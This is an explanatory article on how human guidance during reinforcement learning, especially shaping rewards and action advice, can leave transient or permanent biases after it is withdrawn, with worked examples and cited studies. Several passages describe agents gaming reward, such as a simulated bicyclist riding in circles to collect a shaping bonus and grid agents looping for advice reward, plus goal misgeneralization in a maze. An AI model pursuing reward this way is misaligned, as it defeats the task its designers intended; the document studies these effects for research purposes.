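# When human guidance during training permanently biases what an agent values

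## What counts as a lasting bias from guidance?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent (a robot, a game-playing program, a language model) improves by trial and error, using a numerical reward that measures success. Trial and error can be very slow, so people often help. They give the agent extra reward for promising steps, suggest or override its actions, provide a teacher to imitate, put hints in its prompts, or arrange its lessons from easy to hard. Guidance is any help of this kind during training that is not part of the task itself. Withdrawal is the point at which the help stops. After withdrawal, the guidance may leave no effect, a habit that fades, or a habit that remains however much more the agent practices the task.

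### How an agent learns from reward

At each step the agent is in some state (such as a robot's position), takes an action, receives a reward and lands in a new state. Its policy is its rule for choosing actions, usually a probability for each action in each state. Later rewards normally count for less than earlier ones. With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives on the third step is worth $0.9^2 = 0.81$ at the start. The action value $Q(s,a)$ is the expected total discounted reward after the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$.

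The agent has to learn these values from experience. In Q-learning, the best-known method, a step from $s$ to $s'$ with reward $r$ changes a single entry:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,]$$

The term in brackets is an error, equal to the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action, minus the old estimate. The learning rate $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves to correct this error. The agent also has to explore by sometimes taking an action that does not look best. A common method is to act at random on a small fraction of steps and take the highest-valued action on the rest.

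Sarsa, a close relative of Q-learning, replaces the maximum with the value of the action the agent actually takes next. Sarsa is therefore on-policy, meaning that it learns the value of the behaviour it follows, including any detours, while Q-learning is off-policy because it learns the value of the best behaviour while following some other one. If an agent keeps its values in a table, Q-learning's estimates are guaranteed to converge to the right ones no matter who chose the actions. This requires that the agent keep trying every action in every state and that the learning rate shrink suitably. A human could pick every action for the first thousand trips without changing the values the agent eventually reaches. The guarantee no longer holds if the agent stops exploring, and it does not extend in general to agents that use a neural network instead of a table.

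A third family, policy-gradient methods, adjusts the action probabilities directly, raising those of actions that led to high reward.

### Training a language model

A language model is also a policy, where the state is the text so far and the action is the next word or piece of a word. Pretraining teaches it to predict that next piece across a huge body of text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains it to reproduce example responses, and preference optimisation moves it towards responses that human or machine judges prefer. Many developers now add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program can check the answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates what the later stages change with an unfinished sentence about who was US president in 2006. A pretrained Llama model names George W. Bush and then continues with unrelated text about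 plant breeders' rights and calendar trivia, while the post-trained model Tülu 3 answers in two sentences.

The reinforcement-learning stage often carries a penalty for moving away from a reference model, typically the model as it stood when the stage began. The quantity to maximise is then

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the reward for response $y$ to prompt $x$, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the model's response probabilities have moved from the reference model's, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) likens the penalty to an elastic band. For the study of guidance the band is a complication: it pulls the model back towards whatever earlier stages put there, so training under it is not training on the task reward alone. The penalty is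 common but not universal. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an openly documented model family, describes a sequence of SFT, preference optimisation and reinforcement learning, and according to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) the last stage had no such penalty. The Olmo developers also applied reinforcement learning straight to the pretrained model, which gives a rough stand-in for an agent that never saw the example responses.

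### Where guidance enters

Guidance reaches an agent through its reward, its actions, a teacher's policy, its prompt, or the order of its lessons. The channel matters because only some channels modify the agent itself. *Reinforcement learning with human advice* (Najar and Chetouani, 2020) sorts methods by where the advice enters. A trainer can add human reward to the task reward, $R' = R + R^h$. A designer can add a model of the human's feedback to the action values, often with a weight that decays over time, or incorporate the advice into the policy. The least invasive method, decision biasing, changes only which action the agent takes and leaves its internal variables alone. The agent still learns from the consequences of those actions, so the advice can change those variables indirectly.

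In *Opinion-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Dagenais and David (2024) write an adviser's opinions into an agent's policy. The agent crosses a grid of ice with holes in it, and gets a reward of 1 for reaching the far corner and 0 otherwise. An opinion about a move consists of a degree of belief $b$ that the move is good, a degree of disbelief, a degree of uncertainty $u$, and a base rate $a$, which is 0.25 because there are four possible moves. The method converts each opinion to a probability $P = b + a u$ and merges it with the agent's own policy. An adviser who knows nothing about a move ($b = 0$, $u = 1$) contributes 0.25, which favours no move, and one who is certain that the move leads into a hole contributes 0. Even uncertain opinions raised the agents' rewards. But the advice can't be switched off when guidance ends, because it is already part of the policy, and only later learning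 can remove it.

The other channels of guidance work differently. Deleting a hint from the prompt removes the hint, but not whatever the model learned while it was there. Policy distillation trains a student to imitate a teacher's action probabilities, so the student learns the teacher's choices from the start. A theorem shows that one particular form of extra reward leaves the best policy unchanged. Choosing the order of lessons adds nothing to their content, and researchers disagree about how much a trained model depends on that order, a property called path dependence.

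### Four meanings of "what an agent values"

The plainest meaning of "what an agent values" is its action values, which are forecasts of the reward that each action will lead to. If advice distorts these forecasts, the agent misjudges how to get reward, but its goal may be unchanged.

Some agents also learn a reward function from human choices, and a distortion there changes the goal itself. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, give the example of a woman who picks vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and care about her health, and an assistant that watches her choose cannot tell which. They prove that if people consider what comes later when they compare single steps, a standard reward-learning method that ignores this foresight learns each state's long-run value instead of its reward. In their three-state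 example, an intermediate state with a reward of −1 leads to a large prize, followed by a long wait before the next attempt. The trainers prefer the intermediate state only because it leads to the prize, but once the prize is large enough, an agent that maximises the learned reward stays in that state and earns the lowest possible average of the actual reward.

A third meaning, from economics, is the preferences that a person's choices reveal, as opposed to those the person states. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies the distinction to language models. Measurements of either kind can depend heavily on the question format. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) had 24 language models compare 16 values in the abstract and then choose between actions in concrete dilemmas. When the models had to pick a side every time, the two rankings for one large Llama model correlated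 at about 0.2. When they could answer "equal" or "depends" to the abstract questions, that correlation rose to about 0.7. When they could also do so in the dilemmas, the correlation for many models fell to zero or below, because so few firm choices remained to rank. If the question format changes in a before-and-after comparison, that change alone could easily produce an apparent bias of that size.

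Finally, a lasting bias can show up in the stances a language model expresses. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) asked a model 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration, took five answers to each, and had GPT-4o rate every answer as support, neutral or oppose. They defined the model's "value" on a topic as the average probability of each stance. The main advantage of this measure is that it is easy to repeat throughout training. However, it records only what a model writes when asked for its opinion, and the model may act differently when carrying out a task.

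None of these measures can identify an agent's aim directly from its behaviour. A robot that keeps turning left after the advice has stopped may have a poor estimate of the right-hand route, a learned reward for being on the left, or a habit with no estimate behind it, and it would follow the same path in each case. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses the term goal-environment ambiguity for the general problem that a goal can match the training objective everywhere in training but differ from it elsewhere. Better evidence comes from situations where the candidate goals would lead to different behaviour. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) includes a maze where a mouse should fetch cheese that normally sits on a dish. The experimenters tested the trained mouse in mazes where the cheese and dish were in different places, scored it for reaching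 the dish (which had never earned it any reward), and checked that it was still competent in ordinary mazes. If the mouse misses the cheese but reliably reaches the dish, incompetence alone doesn't explain the result. A behavioural test can show little more than this, and it only compares goals the experimenters thought of.

### A robot and two corridors

Bias is measured against an unguided control, an otherwise identical agent that learns the same task without the guidance. A lasting bias is a difference between the guided agent and its control that remains after the guidance ends. It is transient if further training on the task reward removes it, and permanent if no amount of further training does.

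Suppose a robot can reach its charging dock by a left or a right corridor, and for its first twenty trips it follows a person's advice to go left. Reaching the dock gives a reward of 1, the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9, and the learning rate $\alpha$ is 0.1. Both action values start at zero. After the advice stops, the robot takes the corridor with the higher estimated value, except on one trip in ten, when it picks at random. The other corridor therefore gets one trip in twenty on average. For simplicity, each corridor is a single action whose reward is the discounted value of reaching the dock.

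If the right corridor takes three steps and the left takes five, they are worth 0.81 and 0.656, so the robot should switch to the right. But when the advice stops, its estimate is 0.58 for left and zero for right, so it keeps turning left. Each exploratory trip to the right raises the estimate for right, which permanently passes the estimate for left on the sixteenth such trip, about 320 trips after the advice stopped. The bias is therefore long but transient. If the robot doesn't explore after the advice stops, it never tries the right corridor, and the same twenty pieces of advice leave a permanent bias even though the task reward is correct.

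The advice has a smaller effect than the guided robots alone suggest, because about half of the unguided controls also end up turning left. A control chooses its first corridor by a coin flip, and if it goes left, it usually keeps doing so. The advice therefore raises the share of robots that turn left from about half to nearly all, an effect that nobody could see by comparing one guided robot with one control.

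If both corridors instead take four steps, each is worth 0.729, so the task reward gives the robot no reason to prefer either. After $n$ trips down a corridor its estimate is $0.729(1 - 0.9^n)$, so the more travelled corridor always has a slightly higher estimate. Left starts twenty trips ahead and on average gains nineteen trips for each one that right gains. In exact arithmetic, the chance of right ever catching up is $(1/19)^{20}$, which is effectively zero. The robot therefore prefers left forever, without losing any reward, even though the gap between its two action values shrinks towards zero. The bias is permanent in revealed preference but vanishes in action values. It is also fragile, because random variation in trip times would make the estimates fluctuate and change which corridor has the higher one, and the guided robots would end up splitting their trips as the controls do.

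### Three tests

The simplest test is to remove the guide, freeze learning and watch whether the behaviour continues. If it stops at once, it depended on the guide's presence, as with a prompt hint that the model never absorbed. If it continues, and the controls behave differently, there is a lasting bias. The test doesn't show how long that bias will last, because the robot that needs 320 trips to recover behaves the same on the day of withdrawal as the one that never recovers.

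Reversing the guide can mean two things. Advising a second group from the beginning to go right shows whether the content of the advice steers the robots, rather than getting help at all or some quirk of the building. Reversing the advice after withdrawal shows how easily more guidance can undo the bias. Twenty advised trips to the right raise that corridor's estimate to 0.71, higher than anything the left corridor can offer, and even the robot that had stopped exploring changes its route. Its bias was still permanent by the definition above, because the task reward alone would never have shifted it.

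Only the remaining test bears on that second claim. It gives guided and control agents identical further training on the task reward and tracks the gap between them. If the gap closes and stays closed, the bias was transient. If it stays open, the test shows only that the bias outlasted the training budget, and a budget of 100 trips would have missed the recovery at 320. Showing that a bias is strictly permanent requires a proof about the learning rule. It is also hard to keep the training identical when agents choose their own actions, because they gather different data, and a robot that turns left learns mostly about the left corridor. A variant of the test avoids this by training both robots on the same recorded trips through both corridors. Each shared trip then multiplies the difference between their estimates for that corridor by 0.9, with or without exploration, so for this robot the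 obstacle to recovery was missing experience.

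## Can advice given as extra reward be withdrawn without a trace?

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) used a version of Sarsa to train a simulated agent to balance on a bicycle and ride it to a goal. To speed up learning, they gave the agent extra reward for driving towards the goal, but they did not punish it for driving away. The agent learned to ride in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. It collected the bonus while heading towards the goal and received no penalty for the rest of the circle, so it had correctly learned a way to earn the reward on offer.

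Shaping reward is extra reward that a designer adds to guide learning. A small example shows how it can go wrong. An agent in state A can finish, for a reward of 1, or step to B, where the only move leads back to A. With a discount factor of 0.9, finishing at once is worth 1 and finishing after one trip to B is worth 0.81, because the reward arrives two steps later. If a designer adds a bonus of 0.5 for each entry to B, an agent that loops forever collects 0.5 immediately, 0.5 × 0.81 two steps later, and so on, for a total of 0.5/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 2.63. The best policy is then never to finish. Any bonus above 0.19 makes the endless loop worth more than finishing at once.

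### The shaping theorem

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping reward that rules such loops out. The designer assigns a number $\Phi(s)$, the potential, to every state, usually a higher one to states that look more promising. The shaping reward for a step from $s$ to $s'$ is then

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

The agent gains reward when it moves to a higher potential and loses reward when it moves back down. By the theorem, a policy is best under the task reward plus $F$ exactly when it is best under the task reward alone. This holds for any potential, even one that is badly wrong for the task.

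The proof adds up the shaping reward along a path through states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\,[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)] = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The potential of each state between the first and the last is added on arrival and subtracted on departure, so it cancels. If the task goes on forever and the potentials are bounded, $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ shrinks to zero and only $-\Phi(s_0)$ is left. The agent does not choose where it starts, so the shaping changes the total reward of every policy by the same amount and leaves their ranking unchanged.

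The action values follow from the same sum. Suppose the agent is in state $s$, takes action $a$, and then follows some policy. The task rewards along the way have an expected total of $Q(s,a)$ and the shaping rewards add up to $-\Phi(s)$, so the action value under shaping is

$$Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \Phi(s).$$

The potential depends only on the state, so all the actions in a state lose the same amount of value and the best one remains the best. Klassen (2016) points out in lecture slides on the theorem, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, that the identity holds for every policy, so a policy that is nearly best with shaping is also nearly best without it. This matters in practice because agents seldom reach the exact optimum.

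To put the 0.5 bonus into this form, let $\Phi(A) = 0$ and $\Phi(B) = 0.5/0.9 = 0.556$, with zero for the finish. Entering B still adds 0.5. Going back to A now subtracts 0.556 one step later, which is discounted to −0.5 at the start. The loop therefore adds zero in total, and the agent is back to choosing between 1 for finishing at once and 0.81 for finishing after a detour. People sometimes overstate this result, as Bahrpeyma (2026) notes in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. Single steps inside a loop can still add reward, as the step into B does here, but the loop as a whole cannot raise an agent's total above what it would get without looping.

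The lecture notes *Reward Shaping* credit this result to Porteus, who published a similar one in 1975 under the name "transformation method". Ng and colleagues, who are usually cited for it, derived it again and added a partial converse, that only bonuses with the potential form are guaranteed to be harmless in every task. If a bonus lacks that form, two routes from the same state can collect different totals of it. Someone could then construct a task where the route with the smaller bonus is slightly better, and the bonus would lead the agent to take the worse one. Such a bonus can still be harmless in a particular task: a bonus of 0.1 for entering B lacks the potential form, yet the agent still does best to finish at once.

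Ng and colleagues' proof assumed that the designer knows nothing about which moves are possible. In *Calculus on MDPs*, Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) showed that even if the designer can rule some moves out, no other bonus is always safe. The result holds when, wherever a state can lead to two different next states, different actions can lead to them.

The theorem doesn't cover many of the shaping rewards now in use. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), which uses a language model to write reward functions, acknowledges that its rewards lack the discount correction and may include penalties for stagnating, so the theorem's guarantee doesn't apply to them. It also warns that a bonus given at every step can favour longer episodes, as in the bicycle example. A bonus given only once per milestone can't accumulate this way, but it can still change which route earns the most reward.

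### Advice as a starting guess

The theorem compares finished policies. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, worked out what the shaping does while an agent is still learning. Take two Q-learning agents that keep their values in tables. One starts with every value at zero and receives the shaping reward. The other never receives any, but starts with the value $\Phi(s)$ for every action in state $s$. Give both the same experience. After a step from $s$ to $s'$, the first agent corrects its estimate in proportion to the error

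$$r + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a).$$

The second agent's values are higher by the potential of each state, so its error is

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'}\,[Q(s',a') + \Phi(s')] - [Q(s,a) + \Phi(s)].$$

These are the same quantity, so both tables change by the same amount and the gap between them remains $\Phi(s)$. The same argument applies at the next step.

The gap is equal for all actions in a state, so it doesn't affect any rule for choosing actions that depends only on how their values compare. Most common rules are of this kind, including taking the highest-valued action most of the time and a random one otherwise. With such a rule, the two agents are equally likely to choose any given action throughout learning. Wiewiora's argument also extends to Sarsa.

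Potential-based advice is thus a prior, an initial guess about how good each state is, and experience overwrites it. At a learning rate of 0.1, the starting value's direct share in an estimate shrinks by a tenth with each visit and is about half a percent after fifty. Its influence lasts somewhat longer through the estimates of neighbouring states. But Q-learning with a table is proved to converge from any starting point under certain conditions, and where those hold, this kind of advice can bias the agent only temporarily.

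### After the shaping stops

A shaping reward can leave the best policy unchanged while it is on and still affect the agent after it is switched off. Writers often fail to separate these effects. *Action Shaping* (2026), for instance, describes potential-based rewards as ones that leave the best policy unchanged "and can therefore be removed at deployment". This is correct for an agent that has found the best policy and stopped learning, because its stored values, $Q(s,a) - \Phi(s)$, rank the actions in each state correctly. But if the agent keeps learning after the shaping reward is removed, every value it has stored is off by $\Phi(s)$ for the reward it now receives.

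In the earlier example with A and B, a designer could mistakenly discourage the agent from visiting B by setting $\Phi(B) = -0.5$. The true value of being in B is 0.9, since the agent can return to A and finish, but an agent trained with the shaping stores 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4. While the shaping lasts, entering B also adds a reward of −0.45, so the detour still has its correct value of −0.45 + 0.9 × 1.4 = 0.81. Immediately after the shaping is withdrawn, the agent still finishes at once.

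The agent then takes a random step to B while exploring. With a learning rate of 1, each new experience completely replaces the old estimate, so the estimated value of that step becomes 0.9 × 1.4 = 1.26, more than the 1 for finishing. The agent returns to A, which lowers its value for B to 1.134. It still prefers B to finishing, so it goes again, and the estimate for the step drops to 1.02. After one more visit the estimate drops to 0.83, and the agent finishes. The random step has led to two further detours and reduced the agent's reward on that trip to 0.53, whereas an unguided agent that took the same random step would have earned 0.81. After that, the bias no longer affects its behaviour. The advice to stay away from B had drawn the agent to it, because the agent had learned to expect an extra reward for leaving B that no longer comes.

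The learning rate of 1 exaggerates the effect. At a rate of 0.1, the estimate for stepping to B climbs slowly over repeated random detours, peaks at 0.984 after nine or ten of them, and falls back towards 0.81. It never passes 1, so the preferred action never changes, and someone watching only the agent's behaviour would conclude that the shaping had left no trace. If the agent stops exploring altogether, it never enters B again, so the wrong value of 1.4 stays in the table permanently but doesn't affect its behaviour.

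Good advice can leave an agent more to relearn than bad advice. Ng and colleagues recommend a potential close to the best achievable value of each state. With exactly that potential, the agent only has to learn that the best action in every state is worth zero and the others are worth less. When the shaping stops, the agent still has these values. Suppose the task gives reward only at the goal and the learning rate is again 1. As soon as the agent tries a wrong turn far from the goal, the value of that turn rises from negative to zero, level with the right one. Until further updates carry the goal reward back through the table, the agent can take wrong turns in places where it used to choose correctly.

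Wiewiora's argument implies an easy remedy for an agent that stores its values in a table. Adding $\Phi(s)$ to every stored value when the extra reward is withdrawn makes the agent identical to one that started with those potentials as its values and never received any extra reward. In the example, this changes the stored 1.4 to the correct 0.9, and the agent never takes the detours.

Designers more often fade the shaping reward out. *AtomicRL* (2026), which trains robots on long manipulation tasks, gives dense reward for progress and lowers its weight linearly during training. It argues that dense reward speeds up early learning but can later dilute the signal from final success and shift learning towards local gains. A gradual fade at least spreads the relearning over many small corrections. But according to Bahrpeyma, multiplying $F$ by a falling weight $w_k$ loses the guarantee, because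 it breaks the cancellation in the proof. To keep the guarantee, the weight has to go inside the potential, as $\gamma\,w_{k+1}\Phi(s') - w_k\Phi(s)$. None of the schedule-based methods that Bahrpeyma selected for comparison does this.

Once the weight reaches zero, the agent is pursuing the task reward again, whichever way the designer applied the fade, but the effects of what it learned in the meantime may remain. *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026) uses a bonus that in general lacks the potential form and removes it after a fixed number of training epochs. From then on, every policy earns exactly its true reward. But the paper notes that removing the bonus "does not undo earlier shaped updates" or turn the agent into one that trained without it.

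### Where an episode ends

The proof relied on the last term, $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$, shrinking to zero. Most training uses episodes that end, and then the term remains. Suppose the agent can also move from A to a dead end D, which gives no reward and ends the episode. If $\Phi(D) = 2$, the step into D adds 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 in shaping reward, no later step cancels it, and going to D yields a higher total than finishing properly. This shaping has exactly the form that Ng and colleagues prescribe, but it changes the best policy.

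The usual correction, due to Grześ (2017), is to set the potential to zero wherever an episode ends. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) points out that this in effect makes the potential depend on time, since it keeps its usual value at every step except the last. But *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) observes that if the agent is rewarded only for reaching the goal, every episode from a given start that misses the goal then has the same total reward, however close the agent came. The method in that paper therefore leaves the potentials of final states unchanged, which gives up the guarantee but has a stronger effect on learning speed.

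If such shaping leads an agent to the dead end, withdrawing the extra reward restores the correct objective but doesn't correct the agent's habit. As with the robot and its two corridors, the agent can recover only if it still tries the other exit.

Time limits, which many training programs use to end an episode after a fixed number of steps, cause a related problem. In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Kudenko (2025) had an agent cross a square grid from one corner to the other, with a penalty of 1 per step and at most 250 steps per episode. In one setting the potentials were strongly negative, so every ending gave a large bonus, including running out of time. The agents either learned the task very quickly or did not learn it before training ended, and some got stuck oscillating around the place where an earlier episode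 had timed out.

### What a limited training budget allows

Wiewiora warned that a poor choice of potential can greatly delay learning, even though it leaves the best policy unchanged, because potentials act as starting values. An agent whose starting values are too low may need time exponential in the number of states and actions to first reach a goal, because it settles for the first action it tries. High starting values make it try every action, and it then finds the goal in polynomial time if the environment has no randomness.

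Müller and Kudenko tested this in the same grid, with a reward of 1 at the goal and nothing elsewhere. They based the potential on the distance to the goal, which is a perfect guide in an empty grid. They then shifted the potential of every state except the final ones by the same amount, which adds a constant to the reward for every ordinary step. (Lowering the potentials raises this constant, because the agent loses the full potential of the state it leaves but gains only the discounted potential of the state it enters.) The constant doesn't favor any state over another, but it affects what the agent tries next. After its first step in a direction, the agent compares the result with the values of the directions it has not tried. If the constant is too high, a step away from the goal can look better than the untried directions, and the agent repeats it. If the constant is too low, even a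 step towards the goal looks worse than the untried directions.

For each of three starting values, −1, 0 and 1, only the constant that matched it led to the best policy within 250,000 steps. With the other constants, the agents did not improve at all, even though the guidance was perfect in every run and the theorem all but guaranteed that it was harmless. The authors expect, for the version with a penalty per step, that the agents would learn the best policy with unlimited training. By the strict definition the bias is therefore transient, but someone who could train for only 250,000 steps could not have told it from a permanent one.

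The same thing happened with neural networks. In Cart Pole, where the agent has to keep a pole upright on a moving cart, Müller and Kudenko used the pole's angle as the potential. With a constant of zero or below, the guided agents learned faster and better than unguided ones. With a positive constant, they scored close to zero throughout, even though an unguided agent learns the task well. In Mountain Car, where a car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, only two of the constants produced agents that solved the task reliably.

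The size of the potential also matters. *SLOPE* (2026) applies potential-based shaping to agents that learn a model of their environment, and removing the shaping badly hurts their performance on tasks with rare rewards. But performance also falls when the weight on the shaping is too high, which the paper attributes to the signal overshadowing the task reward. Making a potential ten times as large doesn't change the best policy, so if the shaping keeps the potential form in practice, the damage must come from the course of learning.

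Neural networks also weaken the equivalence with starting values. In a table, each state's value stays fixed until the agent visits that state, but in a network, correcting one estimate changes others, so the values of unvisited states may drift before the agent arrives. Bahrpeyma therefore limits the equivalence to tabular learning and to action rules that ignore the absolute level of the values. Many agents that use networks also learn from a store of past steps, which held 50,000 steps in Müller and Kudenko's experiments. Unless the designer recomputes the stored rewards at withdrawal, the agent keeps learning from the old shaping reward until those steps drop out of the store. Policy-gradient agents have a further difficulty because they rarely sample actions that early guidance has made less likely.

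### A running humanoid

The most informative comparison in a realistic setting comes from *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, in which Jeon, Heim and colleagues at MIT used a policy-gradient method to train a simulated humanoid robot to run at commanded speeds. One set of robots received only baseline rewards, for following the commands and moving smoothly. A second also received direct rewards for keeping the torso upright, the body near a height of 0.60 metres and the legs symmetrical. A third received the same advice in potential form. The researchers trained each version ten times and scored them all on the baseline rewards alone.

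All three reached similar scores. The potential form was slightly faster and slightly better, and its results varied about half as much from run to run (a variance of 0.95, against 1.91 with direct rewards and 2.03 without shaping). The two forms of shaping differed more when Jeon and colleagues varied the weight of each shaping reward from a tenth to ten times its tuned value. Robots with heavily weighted direct rewards sacrificed running to collect them, and the reward for an upright torso did the most harm, presumably because a runner has to lean. The changes hardly affected the potential-based versions. Body height shows the same pattern on a smaller scale. With the direct reward, the robots ran at an average height of 0.596 metres, almost exactly the height the designers had picked, compared with 0.639 with the potential form. The height comparison covers only the two shaped versions,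 so we can't tell how far either was from the height an unguided robot would choose.

This experiment did not strictly test the theorem, because the researchers found that training was unstable with the discount factor in the potential and used $\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ instead. A plausible cause of the instability is that, with a discount factor of 0.99, an agent loses 0.01 per step by staying in a state with potential 1, and is penalized even when it improves if the improvement is less than about 1%. Dropping the discount factor fixes this but amounts to adding $0.01\,\Phi(s')$ as a direct reward at every step. That is between a hundredth and a five-hundredth of what the directly shaped robots received, so it is not surprising that the robots behaved roughly as the theorem would predict.

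The unguided robots ran with their legs turned inward, probably because this kept them from falling early in training, and they often fell in fast turns. Robots trained with either kind of shaping did not run this way. If potential-based shaping left the best policy almost unchanged, and the robots trained with it and the unguided robots had all found that policy, they should have handled the turns equally well. More likely, the unguided robots were stuck with a habit from early training, and the advice helped the others avoid it. Here the guidance changed the finished policy in the way the designers wanted. How long that change would last is unknown, because neither Jeon and colleagues nor Müller and Kudenko switched the shaping off and continued training.

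## What happens with advice that the shaping theorem does not cover?

The shaping theorem covers advice expressed as a potential function, which assigns one number to each state. Someone who tells a robot to turn right at a junction is judging an action, and few people could restate such advice as a potential function.

### Advice about actions

In 2003 Wiewiora, with Garrison Cottrell and Charles Elkan, let the potential depend on the action as well as the state. Their "look-ahead" advice adds the shaping reward

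$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s',a') - \Phi(s,a),$$

where $a'$ is the action the agent takes next. The terms along a path cancel as before and leave $-\Phi(s,a)$, so the agent learns the action values $Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \Phi(s,a)$. With a potential over states, every action in a state lost the same amount of value. Here the advised action loses the most, so the agent has to add $\Phi(s,a)$ back to its stored values whenever it compares actions.

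For the robot with two corridors, right is worth 0.81 and left 0.656. Suppose an adviser recommends right and sets $\Phi$ to 0.3 for right and zero for left. Both stored values start at zero, so when the robot adds $\Phi$ to them, it compares 0.3 with 0 and goes right. Going right earns a shaping reward of −0.3, so its stored value settles at 0.51, and adding $\Phi$ gives the correct 0.81. If the programmer forgets this addition, the robot compares 0.51 with 0.656 and goes left, the opposite of what the adviser recommended. Further training with the same shaping can't correct this, because 0.51 is the true value of going right under the reward the robot receives.

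A programmer who ends the guidance by deleting both $F$ and $\Phi$ causes the same reversal until exploration corrects it. With a learning rate of 0.1 and one exploratory trip in twenty, the robot needs seven trips to the right, or about 140 trips in all, before it prefers right again. Without exploration, it never prefers right again. As with a potential over states, adding $\Phi$ to the stored values when the guidance ends avoids the problem.

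This correction suits an agent that picks the action with the highest value, but in some tasks the best policy is random. Xiao, Ramasubramanian and colleagues (2019), in *Potential-Based Advice for Stochastic Policy Learning*, used a grid where two squares next to the goal look the same to the agent but call for different moves, so it has to choose between those moves at random. A policy-gradient agent stores action probabilities and has no action values to add $\Phi$ to afterwards, so the correction has to enter each update. If the agent learns from the full reward of a finished episode, the correction exactly cancels the advice's effect on learning. Xiao and colleagues therefore used an actor-critic method, in which a critic estimates the value of each state and the policy learns from these estimates during the episode. They added $\Phi(s,a)$ to the policy's updates but not to the critic's.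 The advice then affects early learning, and the bias disappears once the critic's estimates have settled.

A "look-back" version, $\Phi(s_t,a_t) - \gamma^{-1}\Phi(s_{t-1},a_{t-1})$, needs no correction, because the remaining term depends on the previous action, which the agent can no longer change. Xiao and colleagues tried both versions in a form of Mountain Car that penalizes effort, with advice to push in the direction the car was already moving. The car learned to reach the goal in one of ten runs without advice, two of ten with a potential over states, four of ten with look-ahead advice and all ten with look-back advice. In the other runs it ended up sitting still at the bottom of the valley. Their convergence proof guarantees only a policy that small changes can't improve much, and sitting still appears to be such a policy. The advice therefore affected which of the two policies the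 agent ended up with, even though the method was designed to leave the objective unchanged.

### Learning a potential from the advice

Potentials over actions can still lose what an adviser meant. If an expert wants to encourage "right" in two neighbouring states and gives it a potential of 1 in both, the shaping reward for moving from the first to the second is 1 − 1 = 0 (ignoring the discount). Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues (2015), in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, give this example and propose that the expert simply state a reward $R^{\dagger}(s,a)$ for each action. The agent then learns a matching potential while it learns the task. Their method, dynamic potential-based advice, treats $\Phi$ as a second table of action values that learns from the negative of the advice:

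$$\Phi(s,a) \leftarrow \Phi(s,a) + \beta\,[-R^{\dagger}(s,a) + \gamma\,\Phi(s',a') - \Phi(s,a)]$$

Here $\beta$ is a learning rate. When $\Phi$ has converged, the bracket averages zero, so the shaping reward $\gamma\,\Phi(s',a') - \Phi(s,a)$ equals $R^{\dagger}(s,a)$ on average. Harutyunyan and colleagues also derived that the shaping lowers the action values by $\Phi_0(s,a)$, the potential at the start of training, so if $\Phi$ starts at zero, the agent would not need to add anything back to those values.

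They tested the method on a 20 by 20 grid with the goal in the corner opposite the start. The advice was a reward of 1 for every move right or down. When they added it directly to the task reward, the agent found a loop that let it keep collecting the advice reward, as in the bicycle example, and its performance got worse over 100 episodes. With the learned potential, it reached the goal sooner than an unadvised agent. In a pole-balancing task with episodes of up to 10,000 steps, the agent averaged 9,982 steps at the end of training with the learned potential and 5,115 without advice.

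### The term that does not cancel

In *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020), Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, including Harutyunyan, found an error in the derivation. When an agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ at time $t$, the shaping rewards from then on add up to $-\Phi_t(s,a)$, where $\Phi_t$ is the potential at that moment. The value $-\Phi_0(s,a)$ is correct only for the first action of the training run. Starting the potential at zero therefore removes the bias for one step, and the bias returns as soon as the agent has learned anything from the advice.

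The mistake is easy to make because Devlin and Kudenko had shown in 2012 that potentials over states can change during training without doing harm. With those potentials, the remaining term is $-\Phi_t(s)$, which is the same for every action, but a potential over actions leaves a term that differs between actions.

The method's other property is also evidence of the error. If the shaping reward comes to equal the advice on average, the agent learns from the task reward plus the advice, which is the direct addition the method was meant to avoid. The good result in the 20 by 20 grid is consistent with this, because the learned potential starts at zero and the advice enters the reward gradually, so 100 episodes may have been too few for the agent to come to prefer a loop.

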